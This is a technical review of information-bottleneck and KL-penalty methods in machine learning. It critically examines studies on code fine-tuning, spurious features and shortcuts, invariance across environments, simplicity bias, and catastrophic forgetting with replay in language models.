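Researchers who add a bottleneck to a transformer have to decide where to put it. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) puts it within the layers of a model that handles both images and text, while *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) puts it in the decoder of a robot's control system.

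The layer also needs some redesign because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, and its attention mechanism combines the relevant ones. Longer texts get more vectors, so limiting the content of each vector doesn't limit the total. The *nonparametric* variational bottleneck limits the number of useful vectors too. It gives each token's vector a mean and a standard deviation, as before, and also a weight. It also adds one extra vector, called the prior, which is the same for every text. When a token's weight is small compared with the prior's, attention goes to the prior and the token has almost no influence. The loss includes one KL term for the content of the vectors and another for their weights.

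Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, applied this design to already trained models. They first set the noise and the weight on the prior so low that the new layers changed nothing. Then they increased both without updating any of the models' own parameters. The models often became better at summarising texts from unfamiliar domains.

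Since these models learned nothing new, the bottleneck must have helped by making them ignore details they would otherwise have used, not by preventing them from learning spurious features. This is evidence that discarding input detail during prediction is useful, but it is not evidence about what a model retains about its training data.

Fehr (2025), in *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, extended the method to fine-tuning, where the model's weights do change. He and his collaborators compared it with dropout on speech, text, graphs and images. Higher is better throughout:

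| Task and measure | No regulariser | Dropout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality in a new language, correlation with listeners | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Identifying the language of parliamentary speech, F1 score | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst demographic group | 49.1% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Missing links in a graph, mean reciprocal rank | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
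| New image classes from five examples each, accuracy | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Recognising private photographs, F1 score | 78.4% | 76.3% | 79.4% |

In a further test on nine unfamiliar image datasets, the bottleneck beat dropout on seven. Fehr describes the gains as modest but consistent, which is fair for the images and the graph but less so for the speech tasks. The bottleneck only tied with dropout on speech quality, and the model with no regulariser did slightly better than either on the parliamentary recordings.

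The comparison with dropout also gives the bottleneck an advantage. Fehr kept dropout at its usual rate of 0.1 but used validation performance to choose the weight of the KL terms from eight values between 1 and one ten-millionth. Dropout at 0.1 made the privacy classifier worse than no regularisation, so beating it on that task shows little. We can't tell how the bottleneck would compare with equally well-tuned dropout.

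For identifying spoken languages, the best weight was the smallest of the eight, one ten-millionth. At that weight, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats would add 0.0001 to the loss. The noise also started at zero. The new layers in that model are therefore very unlikely to have limited information in the way the theory requires.

The toxicity task comes nearest to testing a spurious feature. A classifier may learn that comments mentioning a particular demographic group tend to be toxic, and then misjudge harmless comments about that group. The task therefore measures accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The bottleneck raised this accuracy by about 6 points over the unregularised model, and dropout raised it by 11. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for the bottleneck.

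Fehr then removed the tokens that received the least attention, which improved the bottleneck model's accuracy on the new comments. In one insulting sentence about someone's stupidity, attention concentrated on "boast" and "stupidity" as the other words dropped out. He takes this as a sign that the bottleneck reduces reliance on spurious words. A more convincing test would be to change the demographic terms in a comment and see whether the model's answer changed. The study does not estimate I(X;Z), so the attention patterns are its main evidence about what the models discarded.

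### Fine-tuning on code

The most striking gains come from *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Adding a bottleneck when fine-tuning language models to write code raised the success rate of a single attempt by up to 9 percentage points, though the reason for the improvement is less clear.

Their explanation starts with a *memorization barrier*. They argue that a pre-trained model has already memorised much of the code in the fine-tuning set, and that this traps ordinary fine-tuning in a poor solution. They measured memorisation by averaging the loss on the 20% of tokens in each example to which the model gave the lowest probability. A low score means that the model predicted even the hardest tokens well. The pre-trained model's scores on the code were close to the fine-tuned model's, and much lower than its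 own scores on invented author biographies, which it could not have seen before.

However, biographies are a poor standard of comparison for code. A competent model can use the rules of the language to guess much of a program it has never seen, whereas nobody can guess an invented author's birthplace. A low loss on code may therefore reflect predictability rather than memorisation.

Wang and colleagues also removed the most memorised tenth of the examples and found that single attempts succeeded more often. This suggests that those examples hindered the model, but it would also happen if the model had little to learn from the easiest examples. The best share to remove differed between models and measures: 10% for single attempts by one model, 30% for five attempts by the same model, and about 20% for single attempts by another.

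#### The penalty at layer 20

Wang and colleagues attached a variational encoder to the model's activations at layer 20. It turns the activations for a problem description into a noisy Z, and the loss becomes:

> ordinary loss + 0.1 × (KL term − 0.02 × log-likelihood of the answer given Z)

The input is the problem description, so the KL term limits what Z keeps about that description. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute memorisation to the model's weights, where it is left over from pre-training. Limiting what Z keeps need not reduce this memorisation, and their only argument for a connection is the general idea that compression suppresses memorised detail.

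The loss weights are also puzzling. Wang and colleagues multiply the prediction term by 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50 in this report's form of the objective, and every value they searched corresponds to a β of 10 or more. As in the eleven-bit example, the best representation at any β above 1 is a constant. The ordinary loss does not change this because, as they write it, the model makes that prediction from its usual activations and not from Z. The encoder therefore does best by outputting pure noise whatever the problem, after which the penalty no longer affects layer 20. The penalty may have changed the model before that point. We could tell from an estimate of I(X;Z) during training, but the paper does not report one.

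To study the representation, Wang and colleagues instead paired strongly memorised examples with weakly memorised ones and measured the distance and angle between their activations at layer 20. Ordinary fine-tuning increased the distance, and the bottleneck cut both the distance and the angle by more than half. They conclude that the model now treats the two groups more alike. But a pull towards a single fixed Gaussian would bring all examples closer together, so it would also help to know how much the distances within each group shrank.

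#### Better programs or more consistent ones

The main results are for DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on problems in the hardware language Verilog. The standard measure is *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Wang and colleagues added a stricter version that requires several of the ten attempts to pass. On Eval-Human, a set of problems that people wrote, the results were:

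| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 34.6% | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| Pass@10 | 44.2% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| At least 2 of 10 attempts pass | 42.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| At least 5 of 10 attempts pass | 36.5% | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| All 10 attempts pass | 24.4% | 27.6% | 48.1% |

With ten attempts per problem, the bottleneck model solved slightly fewer problems than the ordinary model, but it solved them more consistently. The ordinary model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 30% of the problems, compared with about 8% for the bottleneck model. Most of the rise in Pass@1 comes from reliably solving problems that the ordinary model solved only occasionally.

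Suppressing spurious features could have this effect. If a model sometimes follows an irrelevant pattern from its training data and sometimes the actual specification, removing the pattern would make it succeed every time. Training that makes the model's probabilities more extreme could also have this effect, because it is equivalent to lowering the *temperature*. Language models choose each token at random according to their probabilities, and temperature controls how strongly they favour the most probable tokens. A lower temperature makes attempts more alike, which often raises Pass@1 and lowers Pass@10.

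The tests at other temperatures fit this second explanation well. Wang and colleagues normally sampled at a temperature of 0.2. When they raised it to 1.0, the model passed all five attempts on 34.2% of Eval-Human problems with the bottleneck and 4.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. They interpret this as robustness, but a model with more extreme probabilities would also be robust to temperature, whether or not it had lost any spurious features.

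Still, more consistent sampling does not easily explain the result. The ordinary model got at least five of ten attempts right on only 41.0% of the problems. If it had repeated its more usual outcome each time, right or wrong, it would have scored about 41%, well short of 52%. For more consistent sampling alone to reach 52%, the correct program would often have to be the ordinary model's most common single answer even though most of its answers were wrong, with the wrong ones scattered among many different mistakes. That is possible, since there are more ways to write a wrong program than a right one. Sampling from the ordinary model at a temperature near zero would show how much of the result this explains.

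Other tests give weak evidence that the bottleneck also extends the range of problems a model can solve. On Verilog problems that a language model wrote, Pass@1 rose from 67.8% to 75.7%, and Pass@10 from 76.9% to 79.0%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Llama-3-8B improved from 56.7% to 61.6% on Pass@1 but only from 79.3% to 79.9% on Pass@10.

Two other sets of figures contain errors. For CodeLlama on Eval-Human, Pass@10 is lower than Pass@5 both with and without the bottleneck, although extra attempts cannot reduce the chance of at least one success. The largest reported gain in Pass@10, from 64.1% to 70.7% for a DeepSeek model on HumanEval, depends on a doubtful baseline. HumanEval has 164 problems, and solving 105 of them gives 64.02%, while solving 106 gives 64.63%. The printed figure of 64.10% matches 100 out of 156, the number of problems in Eval-Human. Other figures in the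 same row also fit 156 problems and not 164, so the row may belong to a different test.

These comparisons included only one training method without a bottleneck, ordinary fine-tuning with a dropout rate of 0.05. Wang and colleagues tuned two extra settings for their own method but did not try stronger dropout, weight decay or a KL penalty towards the original model. They also did not identify a spurious feature that the bottleneck removed. The improvement in single-attempt success is large enough to be useful for generating code, but it is weak evidence for the bottleneck explanation.

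### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, so they can be used to test how much a network needs to keep. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained recurrent networks with and without a bottleneck layer to predict the next step of systems whose motion settles into a characteristic pattern, or attractor. They then tested the networks on rotated versions of those attractors and on attractors that were absent from training. Only the network with a bottleneck layer generalised to both.

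Here the irrelevant detail, rotation, is known from the start. Rotating the input changes every number in it but leaves the underlying motion the same, so a network that has learned to ignore rotation has learned something general. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck layer is necessary for learning this.

Their bottleneck limits the number of units but not the number of bits, which has no upper limit when activations are exact. Beyond a certain width, extra units made prediction only slightly worse, and the layer's activity kept to about as many dimensions as the underlying system had. The network was a *reservoir*, whose recurrent connections usually stay at their random starting values. Adding a trainable layer therefore also lets the network learn a representation, which may matter more than the layer's width. A wide trainable layer is the natural control, and the small effect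 of extra width suggests that it might do nearly as well.

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, measured the information directly. Each unit in their networks outputs either −1 or 1, so a layer with a few units has a limited number of possible states. They counted how often each state occurred on test data and computed the entropy of the layer's state, which here equals the information the layer retains about the input. The ordinary classification loss, without a KL penalty, was enough to make the networks compress towards the end of a sequence, because it rewards pushing the classes far apart.

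In a separate simulation, training moved the activations directly, as though the encoder could compute any function. Each class ended up in a single state. With a penalty for separating activations that had started close together, the classes occupied more states and the entropy was higher, but accuracy did not fall. A classifier could therefore be equally accurate while its representation kept more information than the task required.

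A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so pressure to compress at the last step also affects earlier steps, where the network may still need to remember things. Kopp and colleagues also changed when networks compressed, by giving some of them a signal that the sequence was about to end. The signal contained no information about the label. Networks without the signal had an average entropy of 3.5 both ten steps before the end of a 150-step sequence and at the end. In networks given the signal over the last ten steps, the average entropy was 5.3 before the signal and fell to 2.5 by the end.

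So the signal let the networks remember more during the sequence and compress more at its end. They also learned faster, taking an average of 59 epochs (passes through the training data) to come within 2% of their best training accuracy, compared with 97 without the signal. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five runs of each kind and the times varied widely. Knowing when the sequence will end might speed up learning for reasons unrelated to compression.

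Another test supports their account of how the pressure to compress spreads. Kopp and colleagues replaced stretches of each sequence with random noise. They trained some networks on sequences that always ended with a meaningful stretch, and others on sequences that always ended with noise. The first group later compressed during meaningful stretches, wherever they occurred, and the second group compressed during noise. The networks had learned to compress whenever the input resembled the end of a sequence, even in the middle, where discarding information could do harm. They conclude that compression may help a network with capacity to spare, but that it makes generalisation worse when it uses up memory the task needs.

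## Spurious features that predict the label well

A bottleneck discards information that does not help predict the label, so it has the most difficulty with spurious features that do help. The objective measures usefulness only on the training distribution. If a *shortcut* (a spurious feature that is easy to learn) predicts the label better there than the reliable feature does, compression favours the shortcut.

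### Chance matches, unstable cues and duplicate cues

A *chance match* is noise that happens to agree with the labels in a small sample. One of the ten random bits in the eleven-bit example may do this. The objective would drop such a bit if it were computed from the true distribution, but a network is trained only on the sample. More data solves this problem. The chance that at least one of the ten bits matches every label falls from 27% with five examples to about 1 in 100,000 with twenty.

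An *unstable cue* predicts the label in the population that the training data come from, but not where people later use the model. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier trained on Yelp reviews that learned to associate any mention of food with praise. More data from the same source only strengthens the evidence for such a cue. The bottleneck objective keeps the cue, which is correct by its own standard because the cue does predict the label in the training population.

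A *duplicate cue* repeats information that a reliable cue already provides. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) creates one from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, by training only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The bird and the background then predict the same label in every training image. If each is a single bit, a representation that keeps the bird, the background or both gets the same score under the objective. If recognising the bird takes more bits than recognising water, keeping only the background scores better.

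### A shortcut that beats the reliable feature

Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the input consists of two binary cues. The shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in training and the reliable feature 90%, and their errors are independent. After deployment, the shortcut's agreement falls to 50%, while the reliable feature's stays at 90%. The last column shows the accuracy if someone then retrains only the classifier on top of the representation, using new data:

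| Representation keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use | In use, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 1.58 | 0.83 | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Shortcut only | 1 | 0.71 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Reliable feature only | 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When compression leaves only one cue, it is the shortcut. Of these four representations, the best under the objective keeps both cues when β is below about 0.2, only the shortcut from there to 0.71, and neither above that. No value of β selects the reliable feature alone, because it takes as many bits as the shortcut and carries less information about the label.

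Keeping both cues does not prevent the fall to 50% either, because the shortcut is right more often in training and the best classifier follows it whenever the two disagree. But the representation with both cues still contains the other cue, which a retrained classifier requires and the compressed representation has lost.

### Adding invariance across environments

Training data from several *environments*, such as photographs from different cameras, can separate the two cues. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined such data with a bottleneck and an *invariance* condition. A representation meets this condition only if the same classifier on top of it is the best one in every training environment.

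Suppose the shortcut in the example agrees with the label 98% of the time in one environment and 92% in another, for an average of 95%. How much a predictor should rely on the shortcut then differs between the two environments, so the shortcut fails the invariance condition. The reliable feature passes because it agrees with the label 90% of the time in both. If the shortcut agreed 95% of the time in both environments, it would pass too.

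Ahuja and colleagues proved results for two settings, both with linear models. In the first, a classification task, the reliable features contain all the information the input has about the label. Ordinary training can still put some weight on a spurious feature, which causes no errors until that feature takes a value not seen in training. For example, a classifier might add the reliable feature (0 or 1) to half the spurious one (also 0 or 1) and answer "yes" above 0.75. It is right on every combination of those values. If the spurious feature drops to −1, a "yes" case scores 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong.

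A bottleneck solves this problem because the spurious feature adds entropy without adding accuracy. The proof requires several conditions:

- The reliable features are bounded, and a gap separates the two classes.
- In use, the reliable features take only values that occurred in training.
- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the reliable ones plus independent, bounded noise.

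The spurious features can take any value when the network is deployed. Invariance contributes nothing in this setting and fails without a bottleneck. Ahuja and colleagues also proved that if the reliable features can take new values at deployment, no algorithm can guarantee success.

In the second setting, a regression task, the reliable features contain only part of the information about the target. A spurious feature can then improve predictions in training, so a bottleneck alone fails. Invariance succeeds if the environments are varied enough and there are more than twice as many of them as reliable and spurious features combined. The 95%/90% example is similar, since its reliable feature is also incomplete. Of the methods analysed, only the combination of invariance and a bottleneck works in both settings, which is useful when a developer does not know which setting applies.

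They then tested neural networks on images with built-in or likely shortcuts. Their practical bottleneck was a penalty on the variance of the activations, which limits the entropy only from above. Accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer worked was:

| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape determines the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
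| Coloured digits, a quarter of labels flipped | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Wild animals at a new camera site | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

In the first test, each digit had its own colour in nearly all training images and a random colour in the test images. The bottleneck raised test accuracy by more than 11 points. The theory predicts an improvement when shape is fully informative about the label, as it was here. But the bottleneck was still far from removing the shortcut, since a network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99%.

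The second test is close to the worked example. Shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The bottleneck alone scored 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. It seems to have stopped the network from relying on colour without getting it to use shape.

Invariance succeeded in that test only when Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights using examples from the test distribution. When they used training-distribution examples instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. A developer who already has labelled examples from the conditions of use has much of the information that the method was supposed to replace.

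### When invariance and compression both choose the shortcut

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) describes cases in which combining invariance with the information bottleneck selects the wrong feature. In one, the reliable feature has six values, three for each label, and the spurious feature has one value per label. Both separate the labels perfectly in both training environments, so both meet the invariance requirement. The spurious feature carries 1 bit and the reliable one 2.58 bits, so minimizing information selects the spurious one, and every prediction is wrong if its relation to the label reverses in use.

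This counterexample depends partly on the linear encoder. A nonlinear one could reduce the six values to their sign, which also takes 1 bit. The two features would then tie, so the objective still wouldn't favor the reliable one. To fix this, Deng and Jia propose adding counterfactual supervision, which is information about what the label would be if certain features were different.

### Less shortcut information, the same mistakes

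Removing some information about a shortcut does not necessarily make a model rely on it less. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, trained image classifiers on Waterbirds with ten random seeds per method. With a variational bottleneck, the accuracy of a probe for the background fell from 88.7% to 85.5%. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background also fell, from 59.0% with ordinary training to 54.5% with the bottleneck. This 4.5-point drop is about the size of the uncertainty in the averages, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of the benefit that the bottleneck account predicts.

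The bottleneck severely compressed the representation, reducing its *effective rank* (roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary) from 36 to below 2. Overall accuracy rose by about a percentage point. Training that encouraged the network to represent altered copies of an image the same way left the background slightly easier to decode from the representation, yet worst-group accuracy was 63.1%.

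Sevetlidis also shows formally that adding a feature to the representation can change what a probe finds without changing any prediction, because the classifier can ignore the feature. His experiment does not show the effect of bottleneck strength, because for each method he used the setting whose validation performance was closest to that of ordinary training.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) varied the strength of a different regulariser, the *ridge* penalty, which penalises the sum of the squared weights in linear regression. To measure reliance on a spurious feature, they replaced the object in an input with an unrelated one, for example putting a truck in place of a boat but keeping the blue background, and checked whether the output still followed the original label.

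With no ridge penalty and more examples than input dimensions, the model on average learned none of the spurious correlation. Its reliance on the spurious feature rose with the penalty, and fell only when the penalty was strong enough to shrink the whole output. The penalty can increase reliance because a weight of 1 on one feature adds 1 to the penalty, while weights of ½ on two similar features add only ½ in total. Under the conditions studied, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on familiar data lies in the range where reliance is still rising.

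When features are correlated, a bottleneck tends to drop one, whereas ridge spreads weight over both. With either method, a developer who chooses the regularisation strength by accuracy on familiar data may choose one that increases reliance on the shortcut. Turning regularisation off does not solve this, since Bombari and Mondelli found substantial reliance in two-layer neural networks even with almost no penalty.

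### The case for keeping redundant features

Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, argue that a model should keep as much relevant information as possible, including information that is redundant on the training data. In their toy dataset of six examples, the sum of two inputs predicts the label perfectly, with 2 meaning true and 3 meaning false. Two other inputs predict it less well, so a bottleneck discards them. If a new example has a sum of 4, a model that kept only the sum has no basis for an answer, while both discarded inputs indicate "true".

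Their method first trains a main set of features with a bottleneck. It then masks the 5% of words or image patches that those features rely on most, and trains a second set with a penalty on information that the masking removes. The final prediction averages the two. With 50 film reviews for training, accuracy was 66.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 68.9% with a bottleneck and 75.5% with the second set added.

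They also trained models on Yelp reviews, froze the representations, and fitted a new classifier to each of seven other review datasets. Their method scored highest on all seven. The ordinary bottleneck scored higher than plain fine-tuning on four datasets and lower on three, including one set of film reviews where it scored 83.9% compared with 86.5% for plain fine-tuning.

These tests favour redundancy because each new classifier learned from 1,000 labelled examples of its target dataset, the reason given in the last column of the earlier table. Without such examples, a model that keeps everything relevant also keeps the shortcuts. None of the datasets had a planted shortcut, so the tests could not reveal this problem. The method still compresses, since each set of features has its own bottleneck. Removing both bottlenecks lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 75.5% to 71.3%, but slightly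 raised it in some of the image tests.

### The preference for simple features

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, even without an explicit bottleneck. This *simplicity bias* often favours shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features that vary most across the raw data, and in coloured digits the colour varies most.

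*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to specify the labels once the rule is known. This compresses what the model learns from its training data, rather than the input.

The account explains why more data can either help or harm. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per example, and one that agrees 90% of the time leaves 0.47. If the more accurate feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, using it shortens the total description length only after about 5,500 examples. A larger dataset therefore moves the learner towards the more accurate feature, which helps if that feature is the reliable one and harms if it is a complicated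 shortcut. If the shortcut is both simpler and more accurate, the learner uses it at every dataset size.

Marty and colleagues tested this with digits that carried a simple colour cue or a complicated set of watermarks. They predicted the dataset size at which a network would switch from one feature to another, and their predictions correlated with the observed sizes at 0.976. Actual networks switched gradually, partly because they can use two features at once, whereas the theory compares rules that each use only one.

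### What a reference model adds

A model trained on other data may already favour the reliable feature, and a KL penalty can pass that preference on to the fine-tuned model. In the 95%/90% example, the reference model might give 90% probability to whatever answer the reliable feature indicates, regardless of the shortcut. The two features disagree on 14% of the training examples, and the shortcut is right in 68% of those, so fine-tuning without a penalty produces a model that follows the shortcut.

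If fine-tuning can set the probabilities freely for each combination of cues, the best model starts to follow the reliable feature rather than the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.33. Its training accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, and its accuracy in use rises from 50% to 90%. With a much lighter penalty, such as λ = 0.01, the best model would still follow the shortcut.

The result depends entirely on the reference. If the reference assigns both answers equal probability for every input, it does not depend on the input, so the penalty is a true bottleneck on the output. The fine-tuned model still follows the shortcut at every λ, though less confidently as λ rises. If the reference already relies on the shortcut, the penalty reinforces it. The protection therefore comes from knowledge that the fine-tuning data do not contain and that compression alone does not supply.

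As in the "weekend" example, even a good reference model gives no such protection against a duplicate cue. The penalty can favour the bird over the background only if the trainer computes it on some examples where the two conflict.

Pre-training can also help without any penalty. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model has already learned much of what it needs to recognise complex features, so it can adopt a reliable one after fewer examples. In their terms, if pre-training cut the extra description from 1,000 bits to 100, the model would switch to the reliable feature after about 550 examples instead of 5,500. The same reduction would apply to a complicated shortcut that the model had encountered in pre-training.

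People can supply the outside knowledge more directly by specifying what to discard. Kocak and colleagues had GPT-4o label each review with a concept, such as food. They trained a network to remove whatever allowed a classifier to predict that concept, while keeping enough of the rest to reconstruct the original representation. On film reviews, this improved the F1 score by about 10 points when the link between concept and sentiment no longer held. The concept labels provide the knowledge that an ordinary bottleneck lacks, although Kocak and colleagues describe the method as independent of prior knowledge.

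## Fine-tuning experiments with a KL penalty

Experiments that change only the weight of a KL penalty towards the original model show that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning. The experiments below are much weaker evidence for the bottleneck explanation, because none of them measures what the model retains about its prompts or tests whether it ignores a planted spurious feature.

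### Varying the weight of the penalty

Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks. The tasks were simplifying a text, replying to someone in a given emotional state, guessing the question behind a long answer, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. They used 1,000 examples of one task in each run and repeated every combination of settings with seven random seeds.

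They trained *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead of the full models. An adapter keeps the original weights frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. They used rank 32, so an adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. The product can still change every entry in the matrix, so a small adapter can overwrite a lot. Switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so the KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

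They measured forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. They measured plasticity as the rise in BERTScore, which rates how close a generated answer is in meaning to a model answer, on 1,000 unseen examples of the new task. All the models scored about 81 before training. The averages over the four sizes, in points, were:

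| Penalty weight λ | Forgetting | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Fine-tuning without the penalty lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning. A penalty weight (λ) of 0.001 prevented almost half of the forgetting, and 0.01 prevented more than nine-tenths. Only λ differed between these runs, so the penalty caused the improvement. Few of the experiments with bottleneck layers allow such a clear conclusion.

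The theory did not guarantee this result, since the penalty applied only to the fine-tuning prompts. Evidently, many of the weight changes that made benchmark answers worse also changed the answers to the fine-tuning prompts, so the penalty could limit them.

It is less clear whether a KL penalty is the best way to prevent forgetting. At λ = 0.01, the models also learned 28% less of the new task, and stopping the unpenalised training earlier might have protected them equally well. Comparing the two methods at the same level of new-task learning would settle this. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a large KL weight limited how well a model learned a chat task and a small one reduced how much mathematics it retained.

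### The gain of 0.2 points

At λ = 0.001 the models learned slightly more than without a penalty, and Riemer and colleagues connect this gain to their bottleneck argument. The gain is fairly consistent. It appears at all four model sizes and in 11 of the 12 comparisons between runs that also replayed web text, and the twelfth is a tie. The 3-billion-parameter model accounts for much of it, gaining about 0.5 points on average, compared with about 0.15 for the other sizes. Riemer and colleagues do not report how much results varied between seeds. At λ = 0.01 and above, models of every size learned less than without the penalty.

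This test could not detect most of what the bottleneck explanation predicts. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples and used the same fixed instructions, such as a request to make a title for an article. An unstable cue would therefore help on the test examples too, and a model that stopped using it would tend to score lower. The gain could come from learning fewer chance matches, but learning those is ordinary overfitting, which many kinds of regularisation reduce. Riemer and colleagues could have tested the claim about incidental wording by rewording the instructions after training.

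Several other explanations fit the gain at least as well:

- The penalty may act like a lower learning rate, by making the effective updates smaller.
- It may stop the model from becoming too confident in the exact wording of the training answers, when many other wordings would do.
- The original model already writes reasonable answers, so staying near it may correct mistakes that a model picks up from only 1,000 examples.

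Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size and every λ, after preliminary runs with the 3-billion model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low learning rates in fine-tuning already tend to preserve the original model's features and capabilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, small models learned English and then trained on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Those fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English but needed proportionally more steps. A fair test of the KL penalty would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each λ.

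Evidence on whether adapters themselves reduce forgetting is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that they did, but full fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%). *Forgetting in Language Models* reports a test on mathematical text in which adapters learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

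### Replaying old text

*Replay* mixes examples like those from earlier training into the new data. Since Qwen's training data are not public, Riemer and colleagues used an open collection of web pages instead. Without a KL penalty, adding one web text per task example cut average forgetting from 15.4 points to 5.4 and hardly changed plasticity. Adding three or seven texts helped only a little more.

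Replay worked best with a light penalty. With three web texts per example and λ = 0.001, forgetting was 2.0 points and plasticity was 2.7. The paper also reports a plasticity of 2.7 for the same amount of replay without a penalty, but its figures for the four sizes average about 2.5.

*Forgetting in Language Models* applies the KL penalty to the replayed text instead of the new examples. This is the missing protection discussed earlier, and the model itself can supply the text:

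1. Freeze a copy of the original model.
2. Give the copy only the marker that opens a document, and let it write.
3. Fine-tune on the new data, and add a penalty whenever the model's next-word probabilities on that self-written text differ from the frozen copy's.

The researchers tested the KL penalty while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog code. They measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they computed it on text the model wrote itself or on the public training data of another model, OLMo 3.

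Ordinary next-word training on the OLMo data made forgetting worse than no replay at all. The researchers suggest that this training forces the model to learn another unfamiliar distribution, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions. This explanation is plausible, but Riemer and colleagues removed about two-thirds of the forgetting in their experiments with next-word training on substitute text, perhaps because their web pages were closer to Qwen's original training data. They also tried text generated by the model itself, but found it too uniform to help much. Starting generation from only an opening marker may produce more variety.

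A bottleneck cannot explain why a penalty on replayed text works, because the penalty does not directly limit what the model learns from the new examples or keeps about their prompts. It preserves the model's old predictions. In one test, a 205-million-parameter model still learned mathematical text with the penalty weight set to 10, whereas Riemer and colleagues' models learned little at a weight of 0.1. The two weights are not directly comparable, partly because the KL terms run in opposite directions, but a penalty on old text opposes new learning only where that learning conflicts with the old predictions.

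#### When a model is full

A model needs spare capacity to learn new information, even with replay. One experiment compared two models with 6 million parameters, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. With the KL penalty applied on text the model had generated itself, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained one improved at Spanish only by losing some English, and when the penalty was strong, heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss in Spanish.

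Estimates put the storage capacity of language models at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 6-million-parameter model could hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes, and once it is full, new information has to displace old. This limit applies to information in the weights, not in the activations.

#### Do larger models forget more?

The two studies found opposite relationships between model size and forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, larger models forgot less when the researchers matched them on pre-training loss and fine-tuned them to the same target. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, forgetting without a penalty or replay rose from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest.

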